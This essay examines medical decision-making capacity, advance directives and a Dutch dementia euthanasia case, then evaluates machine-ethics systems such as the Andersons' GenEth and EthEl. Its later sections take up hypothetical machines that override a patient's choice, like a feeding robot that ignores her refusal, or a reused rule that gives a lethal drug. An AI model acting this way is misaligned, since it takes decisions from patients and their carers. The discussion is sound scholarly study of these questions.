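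Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock defended this difference in *Deciding for Others* (1989). They thought the point of assessing capacity is to decide whether a patient's choice should stand, which means balancing respect for the choice against protection from harm, so a patient needs more ability to make a dangerous choice than a safe one. One of the judges in Re T took a similar view: "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required." In *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?* (2022), Berens and Kim reviewed 41 works that took a position on this question and found that 22 favoured such a sliding standard.

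So the man may have the capacity to accept antibiotics but not to refuse them. Buchanan and Brock accepted this, but their critics find it absurd, because he has the same mind and the same facts whichever answer he gives. Brock replied that accepting and refusing are different decisions, which people reach by different reasoning. That is sometimes true, for instance if the man refuses because he believes pneumonia always clears up by itself. But he might also accept for a bad reason, such as mistaking the nurse for his daughter.

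Most doctors accept that they may not override a competent patient for her own good. The philosopher Mark Wicclair further objected that this rule gives her little protection if the standard of competence rises whenever a doctor thinks a choice is dangerous, because a doctor who wants to override her can find that she does not meet it. Brock answered that a finding of incapacity still needs evidence about the patient's abilities, not just the doctor's disapproval. This answer works for a patient who reasons well, but it is weaker for patients near the borderline, since nobody has said how far the standard should rise for a given risk.

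Twelve of the works that Berens and Kim reviewed rejected a sliding standard but still took risk into account. On their view, the ability that a patient needs stays the same, but the doctor should be more certain that she has it when more is at stake. Suppose that honouring an incompetent patient's refusal would be nine times as bad as overriding a competent patient's refusal. To minimise expected harm, the doctor should honour the refusal only if the patient is more than 90 per cent likely to be competent. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50 per cent.

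The two views often lead to the same result, because a doctor will question a doubtful refusal under either. The results differ when the doctor is sure that a patient's capacity is just above the ordinary standard and the patient makes a choice that will kill her. The doctor must respect that choice on the certainty view, but on Buchanan and Brock's view the patient may still not have enough capacity to make it.

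The certainty view seems better because it explains why doctors check competence more carefully when a refusal is dangerous, while still applying the same standard. Govert den Hartogh defends a variable standard in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, but some of his points support extra checking just as well. He says that when a decision has a clear right answer, choosing it is good evidence of ability, and choosing wrongly is grounds for suspicion. He also thinks that if the check shows that a patient who refused treatment lacks competence, her consent would not have counted either.

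Both views require a value judgement. Someone has to decide that one mistake is nine times as bad as the other, and a doctor who values independence highly will choose a lower number than a colleague who has watched confused patients die of treatable infections. Someone also has to set the ordinary standard, and den Hartogh complains that nobody has convincingly explained where a fixed standard should be set.

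Part of the dispute is about the word "capacity". Berens and Kim found that 16 of the 17 works that counted circumstances outside the patient's mind as part of capacity supported the sliding standard, while none of the nine that treated capacity purely as a matter of the patient's abilities did. But agreeing on a definition would not settle what a doctor should do about the man with pneumonia. To treat him against his wishes, the doctor would have to justify either overriding a competent patient or the standard used to judge him incompetent.

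### How often assessors agree

Marson and colleagues (1997), in *Consistency of Physician Judgments of Capacity to Consent in Mild Alzheimer's Disease*, tested whether experienced doctors reach the same verdict on the same patient. They filmed 45 older people, 29 with mild Alzheimer's disease and 16 healthy, in a standard interview about consenting to treatment. Working separately, five doctors from geriatric psychiatry, geriatric medicine and neurology watched every film without knowing who had a diagnosis and judged each person competent or incompetent.

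The doctors agreed 98 per cent of the time about the healthy people but only 56 per cent of the time about the patients, when coin tosses would have produced about 50 per cent. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would give. It was 1.00 for the healthy group and 0.14 for the patients, which is too low to rule out chance. A kappa of 1.00 is inconsistent with 98 per cent agreement, but the gap between the groups is large either way. The doctors had all seen the same answers, so the disagreement did not come from patients answering differently on different days or from doctors asking questions differently. Seven of the ten pairs of doctors differed significantly, which suggests that some were consistently stricter than others.

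In the follow-up, *Consistency of physicians' legal standard and personal judgments of competency* (Marson and colleagues, 2000), five doctors watched films of 10 healthy older people and 21 people with Alzheimer's disease discussing two imaginary treatment decisions, one about a tumour and one about a heart condition. The doctors judged each person's competence under five explicit legal standards in turn, then gave a personal verdict.

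| Judgement about the patients with Alzheimer's disease | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Can express a choice | 84% | not significant |
| Appreciates the consequences of the choice | 67% | not significant |
| Gives rational reasons | between 67% and 84% | 0.39 |
| Understands the treatment and the options | between 67% and 84% | 0.57 |
| Doctor's personal verdict | 76% | 0.48 |

Doctors agreed most often on whether a patient could express a choice, but the kappa was not significant, probably because almost every patient could do it and doctors would often have agreed by chance. They agreed least on appreciation, which requires judging whether a patient has taken in what the facts mean for her.

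The kappa of 0.48 for the personal verdicts is far higher than 0.14, and Marson and colleagues credited the legal standards. They were probably partly right, but 11 of the 21 patients in the follow-up had moderate dementia, while everyone with the disease in the first study had it mildly, and doctors agree more easily about someone who is plainly confused. No comparison group of doctors judged the new films without the standards, so how much the standards helped is unknown.

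Later results range from poor to excellent. Di Fazio and colleagues had five specialists, including a psychiatrist, a geriatrician and an anaesthetist, interview 34 outpatients with schizophrenia in their own way and score the four abilities. The highest correlation between any two specialists' scores was 0.65, and one pair's scores for the ability to express a choice had a correlation of zero. But each specialist made up a scenario from their own field. A patient may cope with a question about an anaesthetic but not one about antipsychotic drugs, so some of the differences in scores may reflect real differences in ability.

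Doctors can disagree about a patient's capacity even when they all read the same description. In *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa*, doctors in Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States judged the same written case of a patient with anorexia. The patient lacked capacity according to 23 per cent of doctors in Japan, 32 per cent in the UK and 35 per cent in the US. These differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance. The larger disagreement was among doctors in the same country, who worked under the same law.

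Agreement was much better at the Maudsley Hospital in London. Two researchers there separately interviewed 55 newly admitted psychiatric patients, up to a week apart, using a structured interview and a clinical one. They agreed about capacity in 91 per cent of cases, with a kappa of 0.82. Four senior clinicians who read transcripts also agreed well, especially once they had a short summary of each patient's history. This sample probably contained more clear cases than a group of people with mild dementia would. When the assessors discussed the cases they still disagreed on, they found that they differed on how inconsistent a patient could be and still have capacity. Some thought one stretch of sensible reasoning was enough to show capacity, while others thought anything beyond trivial contradictions showed a lack of it.

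Doctors' views on assisted dying can also affect their assessments of a patient's capacity. *Value-impregnated factual claims may undermine medical decision-making* describes a survey of Swiss doctors about a patient who wanted assisted suicide instead of life-saving chemotherapy. About 16 per cent wanted to be personally convinced that assisted suicide was the best option before they would call the patient competent, and 26 per cent admitted that their own values influenced their judgement of capacity "rather much" or "very much". A law may let doctors opt out of assisted dying on grounds of conscience, but a doctor who finds the patient incompetent on those grounds takes the decision away from her.

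### Earlier wishes against present ones

Some people try to avoid these assessments by writing an advance directive while they still have capacity, stating what treatment they would want or refuse if they lost it. This works fairly well for someone in a permanent coma. It is much harder to apply to someone with dementia, who may seem content with a life she once said she would hate.

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a real patient with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described. She enjoyed peanut butter sandwiches, painted the same picture every day and read mysteries without following the plot. The student thought her one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin asked what doctors should do if Margo had signed a directive years earlier, refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness she developed once she had dementia.

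Dworkin thought that refusing the treatment would respect Margo's autonomy. He argued that people have experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich or being free of pain, and critical interests in their life going well by their own standards. Critical interests are why people care about raising their children properly or keeping a promise, even when it isn't pleasant. Autonomy matters, on his view, because it lets people shape a whole life according to their values. Margo can no longer do that, so the right to decide belongs to her earlier self, who could, much as a will still binds after its author has died. He allowed that there might be other good reasons to treat her, such as compassion, but insisted that doing so would violate her autonomy.

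Replying in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), Rebecca Dresser doubted that most people care as much as Dworkin supposed about giving their lives a coherent shape, since many take things as they come. People also sign directives knowing little about dementia, and may imagine constant misery. A competent patient who finds an illness less bad than she feared can change her mind, but Margo cannot revise her directive to reflect what her life is actually like. Dresser also questioned whether the earlier Margo's values should govern someone who has lost most of her memories and concerns. She thought doctors should give weight to the interests Margo has now and treat her.

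Dresser's point about ignorance is the easier one to answer. Someone who has nursed a parent through dementia and discussed it for years with her doctor knows what she is refusing. Dworkin's argument is strong in her case, but following it would require a nurse to withhold antibiotics from a cheerful woman for the sake of values she no longer remembers having. The central question is whether a person's past values can still have that much authority, and better information about dementia would not settle it.

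### The euthanasia case in The Hague

In April 2016 a geriatrician in a nursing home in The Hague ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease, a case Buijsen describes in *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands*. The woman's mother had spent years in a nursing home with dementia. Soon after her own diagnosis, the woman wrote that she wanted euthanasia while she was "still somewhat competent" and once she could no longer live at home with her husband. In January 2015 she changed the text to ask for it "when I consider the time right". She told her family doctor that she wanted euthanasia if she ever had to go into a nursing home, but never asked for it to be done. At home she often said that she wanted to die, "but not now".

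After she moved into the home, her husband asked the geriatrician to act on the directive. The woman missed him badly, though another doctor found her cheerful. When the geriatrician asked if she wanted to die, she replied several times that things were not yet bad enough. The geriatrician consulted two independent doctors. Then, with the family's knowledge, she put a sedative in the woman's coffee without telling her. The woman woke during the lethal injection and tried to sit up, and her family helped hold her down while the geriatrician finished.

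Five bodies ruled on what the doctor had done.

| Body | Ruling | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia review committee | She broke the rules on due care | The two versions of the directive conflicted, and she should have stopped when the patient resisted |
| Regional disciplinary board | Reprimand | A directive must be unambiguous, and she should have tried to discuss the plan with the patient |
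| Central disciplinary board | Warning instead of a reprimand | She was at fault, but had prepared thoroughly and consulted widely |
| District Court of The Hague | She acted with due care | The directive was clear enough as a whole, and she had no duty to check it with a patient who could no longer decide |
| Supreme Court | The criminal court was right and the disciplinary boards were wrong | Doctors may interpret a directive in the light of other evidence about what the patient meant |

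In the first prosecution under the 2002 euthanasia law, prosecutors had charged the doctor with unlawful euthanasia or, alternatively, murder, though they asked for no punishment. They did not appeal after she won. The Supreme Court's procurator general took the criminal and disciplinary cases to that court to clarify the law, so the ruling had no legal effect on the doctor, according to the Dutch Supreme Court's *Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia* (2020).

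In April 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court held that a doctor may act on a written request for euthanasia from a patient with advanced dementia if the request specifically covers the time when she can no longer express her will. The usual conditions for euthanasia still apply, and the doctor should normally consult two independent colleagues rather than one. The patient's current words or behaviour can still rule out euthanasia if they show that her condition is not the one she wrote about. The court also accepted that a doctor may sedate a patient beforehand if she might behave unpredictably. It added that the outcome in such cases "will never be self-evident" (Dutch Supreme Court, 2020).

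The five bodies had almost the same facts. Much of their disagreement was about how to read an ambiguous directive, and a clearer one would have removed that part. The Supreme Court's conditions should help people write clearer directives. But the geriatrician had said she would have gone ahead even if the woman had told her no, because dementia had made such words meaningless. The regional board thought that patients with dementia keep the right to refuse euthanasia. A clearer directive would not reconcile those two positions, which are close to Dworkin's and Dresser's.

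Buijsen thinks the Supreme Court may have read the law correctly but did not show that it had. The judges relied on what members of parliament had said some twenty years earlier and never mentioned the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects both life and private life. He also points out that the law allows a doctor to use a directive when the patient can no longer express her will. Read literally, that would cover only someone in a deep coma, but the woman in The Hague could still say "not now".

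Dutch doctors reported 947 cases of euthanasia involving dementia from 2012 to 2019, and only 14 of them relied on a written directive. In the others, the patient could presumably still request it.

Other jurisdictions give earlier wishes different weight. Jersey's assisted dying law, which received Royal Assent in July 2026, includes a "waiver of final consent" for people who lose capacity before the planned date. In *Medmoune v France*, also in 2026, a man had asked in advance to be kept alive in all circumstances, and his doctors sought to withdraw life support against his family's wishes. According to the March issue of 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report*, the European Court of Human Rights found no violation of his right to life and repeated that states need not make directives binding. A directive therefore carries less weight when it demands treatment than when it refuses it,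 because doctors have their own duties about what treatment is appropriate.

### Adolescents and emergencies

The law presumes that adults have capacity and that children lack it. *Children and bioethics* notes that this raises the question of how good children's decision-making must be to overcome that presumption. In England, people aged 16 or 17 can consent to treatment, and so can younger children who understand it well enough, but the courts can override their refusals. English law therefore treats consent and refusal differently for adolescents, a distinction Wicclair objects to for adults.

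In 1990 a 15-year-old Jehovah's Witness with leukaemia refused blood transfusions. The judge found him intelligent and sincere, but authorised the transfusions because he thought the boy did not grasp what dying would be like. When he turned 18 he refused them again, and he died. Few adults who refuse blood know what dying will be like either, so the judge held him to a higher standard than adults have to meet. That standard can be defended, since teenagers often drop their parents' beliefs if they live long enough. But this boy kept his, and he had years of treatment that he thought sinful.

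Emergency research raises a different problem, because someone whose heart has stopped can't consent. If researchers could never enrol such patients, doctors would keep using treatments that nobody had properly tested. Since 1996, American rules have allowed some of these trials without prior consent if the condition is life-threatening, the existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and participants might benefit. The researchers must also consult the community beforehand.

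In PARAMEDIC2, a British trial that Gavin Perkins and colleagues published in 2018, paramedics gave either adrenaline or a placebo to about 8,000 people in cardiac arrest. After 30 days, 3.2 per cent of the adrenaline group were alive, compared with 2.4 per cent of the placebo group, but severe brain damage was more common among the survivors who had received adrenaline. Doctors had used the drug for decades without knowing this. People could opt out of the trial by wearing a special bracelet, but only if they had heard of it. Almost everyone agrees that the knowledge was valuable, but people disagree about whether its value, together with a fair chance of benefit, is enough to replace a person's permission.

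### What better procedures can and cannot fix

Some disagreement about consent comes from plain mistakes. Health workers interviewed for *Assessing Older Adults’ Decision-Making Capacity for Independent Living* described colleagues who think a patient has capacity for every decision or for none, or who treat a cognitive impairment as proof of incapacity. Training can correct both errors. Structured interviews and fuller clinical notes should also help, as they seem to have done at the Maudsley. Hospitals could also film difficult assessments for a second doctor to check.

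A structured test still needs a pass mark. *Assessing the Competence of Persons With Alzheimer's Disease in Providing Informed Consent* compared two pass marks on the same 37 patients. 31 patients failed on at least one ability when the mark was based on how healthy people scored, and 23 did when it was based on expert judgement. The choice of mark therefore changed whether at least eight patients were judged to have capacity, although their answers were the same. Expert judgement may not settle which mark to use, because experts disagree about the patients whose results depend on it.

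Di Fazio and colleagues calculated their standard from the scores of patients and healthy volunteers. It classed 23 of their 34 patients as unable to consent to treatment, yet the researchers had accepted all 34 patients' consent to take part in the study. That decision is easy to defend if answering questions is safe and needs less ability than a treatment decision, but this defence relies on Buchanan and Brock's sliding standard.

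Raising the pass mark on a capacity test would protect more confused patients from fatal refusals, but it would also lead doctors to override more patients who understood their decision and treat them against their will. As with safeguards for assisted dying, researchers can estimate the size of both effects but cannot say how much of one harm to accept to reduce the other. Software that ran the test would only apply someone's answer more consistently. Whoever sets the pass mark should publish it with their reasons, so that patients who fail can challenge it as well as their score.

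## The view that machines should decide only where professionals agree

If software can only apply somebody's answer more consistently, a cautious policy is to give it only answers that nearly everyone accepts. Susan Anderson, a philosopher, and Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, have argued for this for years. In *GenEth* (2014), they held that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree about what is right. Tatjana Kochetkova proposes a similar limit for medicine in her chapter of van Rysewyk and Pontier's collection. Machines would decide only cases with a robust medical consensus, and people would decide the others, at least until the experts agree.

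Kochetkova starts from the premise that there is no accepted moral theory. Utilitarians judge actions by their consequences, while deontologists think some acts are wrong whatever good they do, so a programmer who builds in either theory takes a side. She thinks limiting machines to cases where professionals agree would exclude few decisions, because most situations in care are typical and have undisputed answers. She offers no figures, but a home-care robot does spend most of its day on tablets, meals and glasses of water.

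Anderson and Anderson put more weight on how much people already agree about. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* (2009), they complained that people who think all moral views are equally good dwell on unresolved issues such as abortion and overlook the many settled ones. They thought medicine had more settled cases than most fields because doctors, insurers and hospital ethics boards had discussed real cases they had to resolve. They later added that we are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat each other. That is plausible for a robot that fetches a book, but less so for one that a patient asks for a lethal drug, because most objections to euthanasia apply whether a person or a machine gives the drug.

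### Single cases and whole domains

In *GenEth*, the Andersons barred machines from particular decisions. They went further in their chapter of van Rysewyk and Pontier's collection, saying that if ethicists turn out to disagree about correct behaviour in certain domains, "we should not permit machines to make decisions in these domains".

If the limit applies to decisions, the 84-year-old woman's robot can go on reminding her about tablets and meals, and hands over to a person when she says she would like help to die. If it applies to domains, whether she can keep the robot depends on how the domains are defined. A robot licensed for "medicine reminders" could stay in her home. If the domain were "care of people with a terminal illness", her heart failure would mean she lost the robot, although almost nothing it does for her is controversial.

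A ban on domains has the advantage that a regulator can enforce it before anyone sells a robot. But patients raise matters outside a robot's permitted domain, as the woman did when she replied to her reminder. A ban on decisions lets the robot do more good, but it works only if the machine can recognise a disputed case. Mark Waser, in another chapter of the same collection, writes that any ethical medical machine needs a way to recognise situations that are beyond its expertise and require a human specialist. Software that classed the woman's words as another refused tablet would not apply the ban.

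It seems sensible to use both. A hospital could keep machines out of assessing psychiatric patients for euthanasia, since nearly every decision there is open to dispute, and let them work elsewhere on the condition that they hand over disputed cases. This fits the Andersons' later paper, *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015), which ruled out machine decisions on questions where ethicists have reached "no consensus at present". Machines could therefore be allowed to decide more questions if ethicists come to agree on them.

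### How agreement becomes a rule

The Andersons began with a theory that W. D. Ross published in 1930. Ross held that we have several duties, such as keeping promises and not harming people, and that each one binds us unless a stronger one overrides it. He left it to intuition to decide which duty is stronger in a given case. That doesn't help a programmer, so the Andersons wanted a program to learn how to decide from cases on which experts already agreed.

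The Andersons chose a common dilemma. A competent adult has refused a treatment that a doctor recommended, and the doctor must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The choice involves three duties: respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good. The Andersons scored each action on each duty, from −2 for a strong violation to +2 for strong satisfaction, with 0 for a duty that isn't involved.

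In their worked example, a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. He understands the consequences, and the complications he risks are unlikely to be severe.

| Duty | Accept the refusal | Try again |
|---|---|---|
| Respect autonomy | +2 | −1 |
| Avoid harm | −1 | +1 |
| Do good | −1 | +1 |
| Plain total | 0 | +1 |

According to Anderson and Anderson, medical ethicists would accept this refusal. Adding up the scores gives the opposite answer, so the program needs some other way to combine them.

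The program uses inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that searches for a logical rule to fit a set of examples. It first subtracts the scores of the worse action from those of the better one. For the religious patient, accepting scores 3 higher on autonomy and 2 lower on each of the other duties, which gives the pattern (3, −2, −2). A correct rule must cover that pattern but not its reverse, (−3, 2, 2), which would make trying again the better action.

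Suppose a second patient refuses the same antibiotic out of an irrational fear. The Andersons hold that irrational fears make a decision less than fully autonomous, as do pain, the effects of medication and values that are likely to change. Accepting this refusal therefore scores only +1 on autonomy. If the ethicists say that the doctor should try again, the pattern to cover is (−2, 2, 2) and the one to exclude is (2, −2, −2).

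The program starts with a rule so loose that any action counts as better than any other. It then raises the minimum difference required on each duty until the rule no longer covers the wrong patterns. If this also excludes a right pattern, the program adds an alternative clause to cover it. For these two patients, a rule with two clauses would be enough. One action is better than another if it is ahead by at least 3 on autonomy, or if it is behind by no more than 2 on autonomy and no more than 1 on avoiding harm.

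The full problem had 18 possible patterns. Two levels of autonomy, three of harm and three of lost benefit would give that number. The Andersons supplied the answers to four, and from these the program learned a rule that gave what they considered the right answer to the other 14. Under this rule, a doctor should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause any harm or lose the patient a great deal of benefit. The Andersons built the rule into MedEthEx, a program that advises health workers on refusals.

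Anderson and Anderson say they had proved that giving each duty a fixed weight would not work, and the refusal rule shows why. Suppose only autonomy and harm are at stake for two patients. The first patient's refusal is not fully autonomous and risks some harm, so accepting it scores +1 for autonomy and −1 for harm, while trying again scores −1 and +1. The rule favours trying again, which requires harm to weigh more than autonomy. The second patient's refusal is fully autonomous and risks great harm, so accepting it scores +2 and −2, while trying again scores −1 and +2. The rule favours accepting this refusal, which requires harm to weigh less than three-quarters as much as autonomy, so no pair of weights can meet both conditions.

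GenEth, the program the 2014 paper is named after, drops the fixed list of duties. An ethicist enters a dilemma, its morally relevant features, how strongly each is present, and the better action. If the better action has more of a feature, the program infers a duty to maximise it, and otherwise a duty to minimise it. When two cases have identical scores but opposite answers, the program flags a contradiction, and the ethicist has to add a feature that distinguishes them or use a finer scale. The paper's main example is about when a car should take control from its driver. The Andersons had to double the range of scores for harm to people when they added a case in which the driver was braking for a bale of hay with another vehicle close behind.

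With this method, unlike many newer forms of machine learning, an engineer can trace each clause of the rule back to the cases that produced it and show a patient's family why the machine reached its decision. The method's weakness is that somebody has to decide whether a refusal is "fully autonomous" before the rule can apply. This is close to the judgement about capacity on which Marson's five doctors so often disagreed, so two doctors could use the same rule for the same patient and reach opposite results.

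The training answers are also open to question. The Andersons took them from Buchanan and Brock's *Deciding for Others* and said they believed that bioethicists agreed with those answers, but they didn't measure the agreement. The book's sliding standard of capacity is disputed, though bioethicists may still agree about simple refusals.

### The Ethical Turing Test

The Andersons tested GenEth with their Ethical Turing Test, which compares a machine's choices with those an ethicist makes in the same dilemmas. The machine passes if enough of the answers match. The test is modeled on Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine's intelligence by whether its conversation could pass for a person's.

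Five ethicists, including the project's own, answered 28 multiple-choice questions about medicine reminders, refusals of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The paper's wording suggests 28 questions on each subject, but its total of 140 answers works out to 28 for each ethicist. Of those answers, 123, or about 88 per cent, matched the program's.

That figure somewhat overstates the program's performance. It includes answers from the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. Without those answers, the match falls to 95 out of 112, or 85 per cent. The program had also learned from about 60 per cent of the cases in the test, so for those cases the test mostly measures whether other ethicists accept the answers the project had supplied.

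Anderson and Anderson point out that a majority of the five agreed with the program on each of the 28 questions, and they take this as evidence of a consensus. But the panelists gave 17 dissenting answers on 11 questions, with no more than two on any one question, so the panel must have split three to two on six of them. Since the project's ethicist always sided with the program, the four outsiders were evenly divided on those six.

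| Agreement required among the five ethicists | Questions the machine could decide |
|---|---|
| At least three | 28 |
| At least four | 22 |
| All five | 17 |

Some of the dissent might have disappeared with discussion. The Andersons thought clearer wording would improve the match, and they don't report asking the ethicists to compare their reasons. A few of the splits may therefore have been hard cases rather than contested ones.

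The most disputed subject was whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment, the dilemma on which the Andersons had first demonstrated their method. They replied that such a sensitive decision is an unlikely job for a machine anyway. That reply fairly applies their own policy, but the best-known example of a rule learned from consensus still comes from an area where the consensus turned out to be weak.

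### A euthanasia case with no agreed answer

In the earlier case, two doctors disagree about giving a lethal drug to a woman with clear capacity. To enter her case in GenEth, an ethicist would name two actions, giving her the drug and declining to give it, and score each. Both doctors would probably score giving the drug at +2 for autonomy. On avoiding harm, one might score it +1 because it spares her a bad death, and the other −2 because it kills her. The doctor who objects might also want to add a feature that the supporter would leave out, such as whether a doctor intentionally ends a life.

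Suppose the two doctors compromise on the scores. Someone must still tell the program which action is better, and the Andersons require that answer to come from a consensus of ethicists, which doesn't exist. If both doctors' answers are entered, the same pattern of scores counts as both right and wrong, and no rule can fit both answers. The program would flag a contradiction and request a new feature to distinguish the two cases, but no feature could do so, because both answers are about the same case.

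A team that entered only the supporter's answers would not have this problem. The program would learn a clear rule in favour of giving the drug, and it would pass if the team tested it on like-minded ethicists. The software can check that the answers are consistent with each other but not that anyone else accepts them, so people have to enforce the consensus rule themselves before they enter a case.

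Reusing an old rule for a new kind of case is also risky. The Andersons' reminder robot, EthEl, runs on the rule the program learned from refusals, with "tell the nurse" in place of "try again". Somebody could just as easily replace "accept the patient's decision" with "give the drug". The woman's request is fully autonomous, so the rule would then favour giving her the drug, although the people whose answers trained the program had agreed only about respecting refusals. Language models will respond to such a case even if professionals have not agreed on an answer.

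GenEth could still help the doctors identify where they differ. Anderson and Anderson note that a dispute may be about which features matter, how strongly each is present, or how much each should count. A palliative specialist may settle the dispute if the two doctors differ only over how bad her last weeks will be, but more information about her illness won't help if one of them thinks killing by a doctor is wrong in itself. In 2009 the Andersons hoped that this kind of analysis would resolve some seemingly contentious disputes. That seems unlikely for euthanasia, since both sides have known for decades roughly what they disagree about.

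### Who has to agree, and how many of them

Kochetkova asks for a medical consensus and the Andersons for a consensus of ethicists, and these could easily differ. In their preface, van Rysewyk and Pontier describe Kochetkova's consensus cases as those for which professional codes of conduct already exist. But a code does not guarantee consensus, since American doctors still disagree about assisted suicide even though the American Medical Association's code covers it.

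The choice of experts can sometimes determine the answer. In the British Medical Association's survey, about three-quarters of palliative doctors opposed a law allowing doctors to prescribe lethal drugs, while most anaesthetists and emergency doctors supported one. If two-thirds were enough for a consensus, a panel of palliative doctors would reach one against the law, but a panel of mixed specialties might not reach one at all.

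A defender of the view can answer this by requiring agreement within each group that has relevant experience, including nurses and patients, and not just across the whole panel. Euthanasia would then clearly fail the test, as it should, and a second reminder about insulin would probably pass. However, this gives each group a veto. Somebody also has to exclude people who are misinformed, such as a doctor who rejects all vaccines, without excluding people merely for holding an unpopular view. That takes judgement, but medical schools and licensing boards already make similar judgements about competence, usually without settling who is right about euthanasia.

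The required level of agreement should depend on how much harm a mistake could do. Agreement among three out of five ethicists may be enough for sending a patient an extra reminder, which at worst annoys her. If the act might kill her, even one dissenter in five is a serious warning. People who disagree about euthanasia can still agree that death is irreversible, so they may find it easier to agree on which decisions need a high threshold than on the decisions themselves. But any exact threshold, whether 80 or 95 per cent, is a compromise between delaying some good decisions and letting a machine act against the views of a substantial minority. Whoever sets the threshold should publish it, along with the membership of the panel.

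### When the consensus is wrong

Doctors' former practice of hiding cancer diagnoses shows the danger of training a machine on a consensus. If GenEth had existed in 1961 and been trained on cases from the doctors Oken surveyed, it would have learned to keep the diagnosis from patients. About nine in ten of those doctors would have agreed with it, slightly more than the 88 per cent agreement GenEth achieved in 2014. A machine can therefore score well on a test like the Andersons', which measures agreement with the judges, even if all the judges are wrong.

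Anderson and Anderson cite the modern agreement that slavery is wrong as proof that ethics can reach settled answers. They also mention that people did not always accept this, and a machine built on the earlier opinion would have defended slavery.

One reply is that following the experts is still reasonable for anyone who can't tell which of their opinions will later look foolish. A newly qualified doctor in 1961 would probably have withheld a cancer diagnosis too. This is true, but doctors can change their minds one at a time. Some started telling patients the truth while most of their colleagues still disapproved, and by 1979 nearly all doctors preferred to tell. Thousands of copies of a program would have kept withholding the diagnosis until somebody changed the code, and dissenting doctors would have had fewer patients to learn from.

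A more convincing reply is that both proposals are open to revision. Kochetkova calls her limit provisional, and the Andersons want their framework to allow for updates. Because GenEth links each clause to its training cases, its makers could find the clauses that depend on an answer ethicists no longer accept. This would require putting the old cases to a new panel every few years. The panel should include patients, who had more reason than doctors to object to the silence about cancer. Regular review would correct mistaken rules sooner, but it would not help patients whose cases the machine had already decided.

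### Other theories that fit the same cases

Even when experts judge a set of cases correctly, their agreement doesn't show why they are right, and another explanation of the same judgments may imply different answers to new cases. Lucas and Comstock (2015) raise this objection in *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* by describing a rival machine, HedonMed. It would follow a kind of utilitarianism on which an action is right if it produces enough happiness, counting everyone's equally, even if another action would produce more.

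HedonMed's makers would calibrate it on the same expert judgements as EthEl, so at first the two would give much the same answers about when to remind a patient and when to call a nurse. But Lucas and Comstock think those answers are right because they produce enough happiness, and they treat expert opinion as only a starting point. As HedonMed gathered more information, its answers might come to differ from EthEl's. They believe EthEl would never override a fully autonomous patient, while HedonMed would do so on the rare occasions when her welfare required it.

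HedonMed would use rules of thumb when it had too little time or information to finish a calculation. Lucas and Comstock imagine a hospice patient in severe pain whose relatives argue about whether morphine would dull his mind and set a poor example. They think that until the facts are known, he may follow rules such as not putting up with unnecessary suffering, and take the morphine. The Andersons' program might well favour the same choice, but its duties would not be temporary substitutes for a calculation.

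Lucas and Comstock mistakenly describe EthEl as adding up its scores and choosing the higher total. Under that method, the doctor would have been told to keep pressing the religious patient, as the table of his scores shows. But their objection still holds, because it depends only on the fact that more than one theory can fit the agreed cases.

The Andersons can reply that, whichever theory is true, they need only a rule that gives the accepted answer in accepted cases and a machine that stops elsewhere. A designer could turn the objection into a safeguard by running both programs and calling a person whenever they differ. This would catch only some disputed cases. For the woman who wants a lethal drug, a rule that stressed autonomy and a calculation of happiness might both favour giving it to her, and neither contains the idea that a doctor must never kill. The programs would then agree,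 so no person would be called, even though doctors are divided over the case.

HedonMed also does not resolve the disagreement about euthanasia. Calculating whether a law that spares 1,000 people a bad death is worth five deaths from unnoticed pressure requires a weight for each, and people dispute those weights. Computers have improved enormously since Lucas and Comstock thought that the technology for HedonMed did not yet exist, but this does not settle the dispute. Lucas and Comstock also accept that HedonMed should withhold a decision that everyone around it would find wildly inhumane, because those people would otherwise switch it off. Professional opinion would therefore limit their machine too, for practical reasons if not moral ones.

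### Not acting is also a choice

Tolmeijer and colleagues object that when a machine leaves a disputed question alone, its inaction is still a moral choice and may deprive people of benefits. Fabio Fossa gives an example in Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019), *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, a paper in which several researchers defend work on ethical machines. A robot feeds a patient who is very weak but whose judgement is intact. She decides to stop eating and let herself die, but the robot keeps feeding her. The robot is safe in the usual sense because it never hurts her physically, but it overrides her decision at every meal.

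If the robot stopped feeding her, it would be acting on her decision before anyone had checked it. Neither continuing nor stopping is neutral, so a designer who says that the robot should "do nothing" in disputed cases has to specify which one that means. The same problem arises for the woman with heart failure, whose robot will send another reminder in the morning unless somebody has programmed it not to.

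The best reply is that professionals who disagree about a question often agree about what a machine should do when it comes up. The two doctors who disagree about euthanasia would both want to know that a patient had asked for it. They therefore agree that the machine should tell them, even though they disagree about how to respond to her. EthEl already works this way for medicines. Anderson and Anderson describe a scenario in which a resident who is busy talking puts off taking his tablet, and the robot accepts the delay. Later, when missing the dose would soon leave him in a lot of pain, he ignores a second reminder, and the robot fetches a nurse.

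This reply works only if there is someone to tell and time to tell them. Kochetkova admits that handing over the decision is not always possible, as when a driverless car is in a crash that will kill someone whatever it does. The car can either stop making decisions or choose at random, and she finds neither acceptable. Such emergencies are rarer in home care, but agreeing that a robot should call a nurse doesn't settle what it should do in the hours before the nurse arrives.

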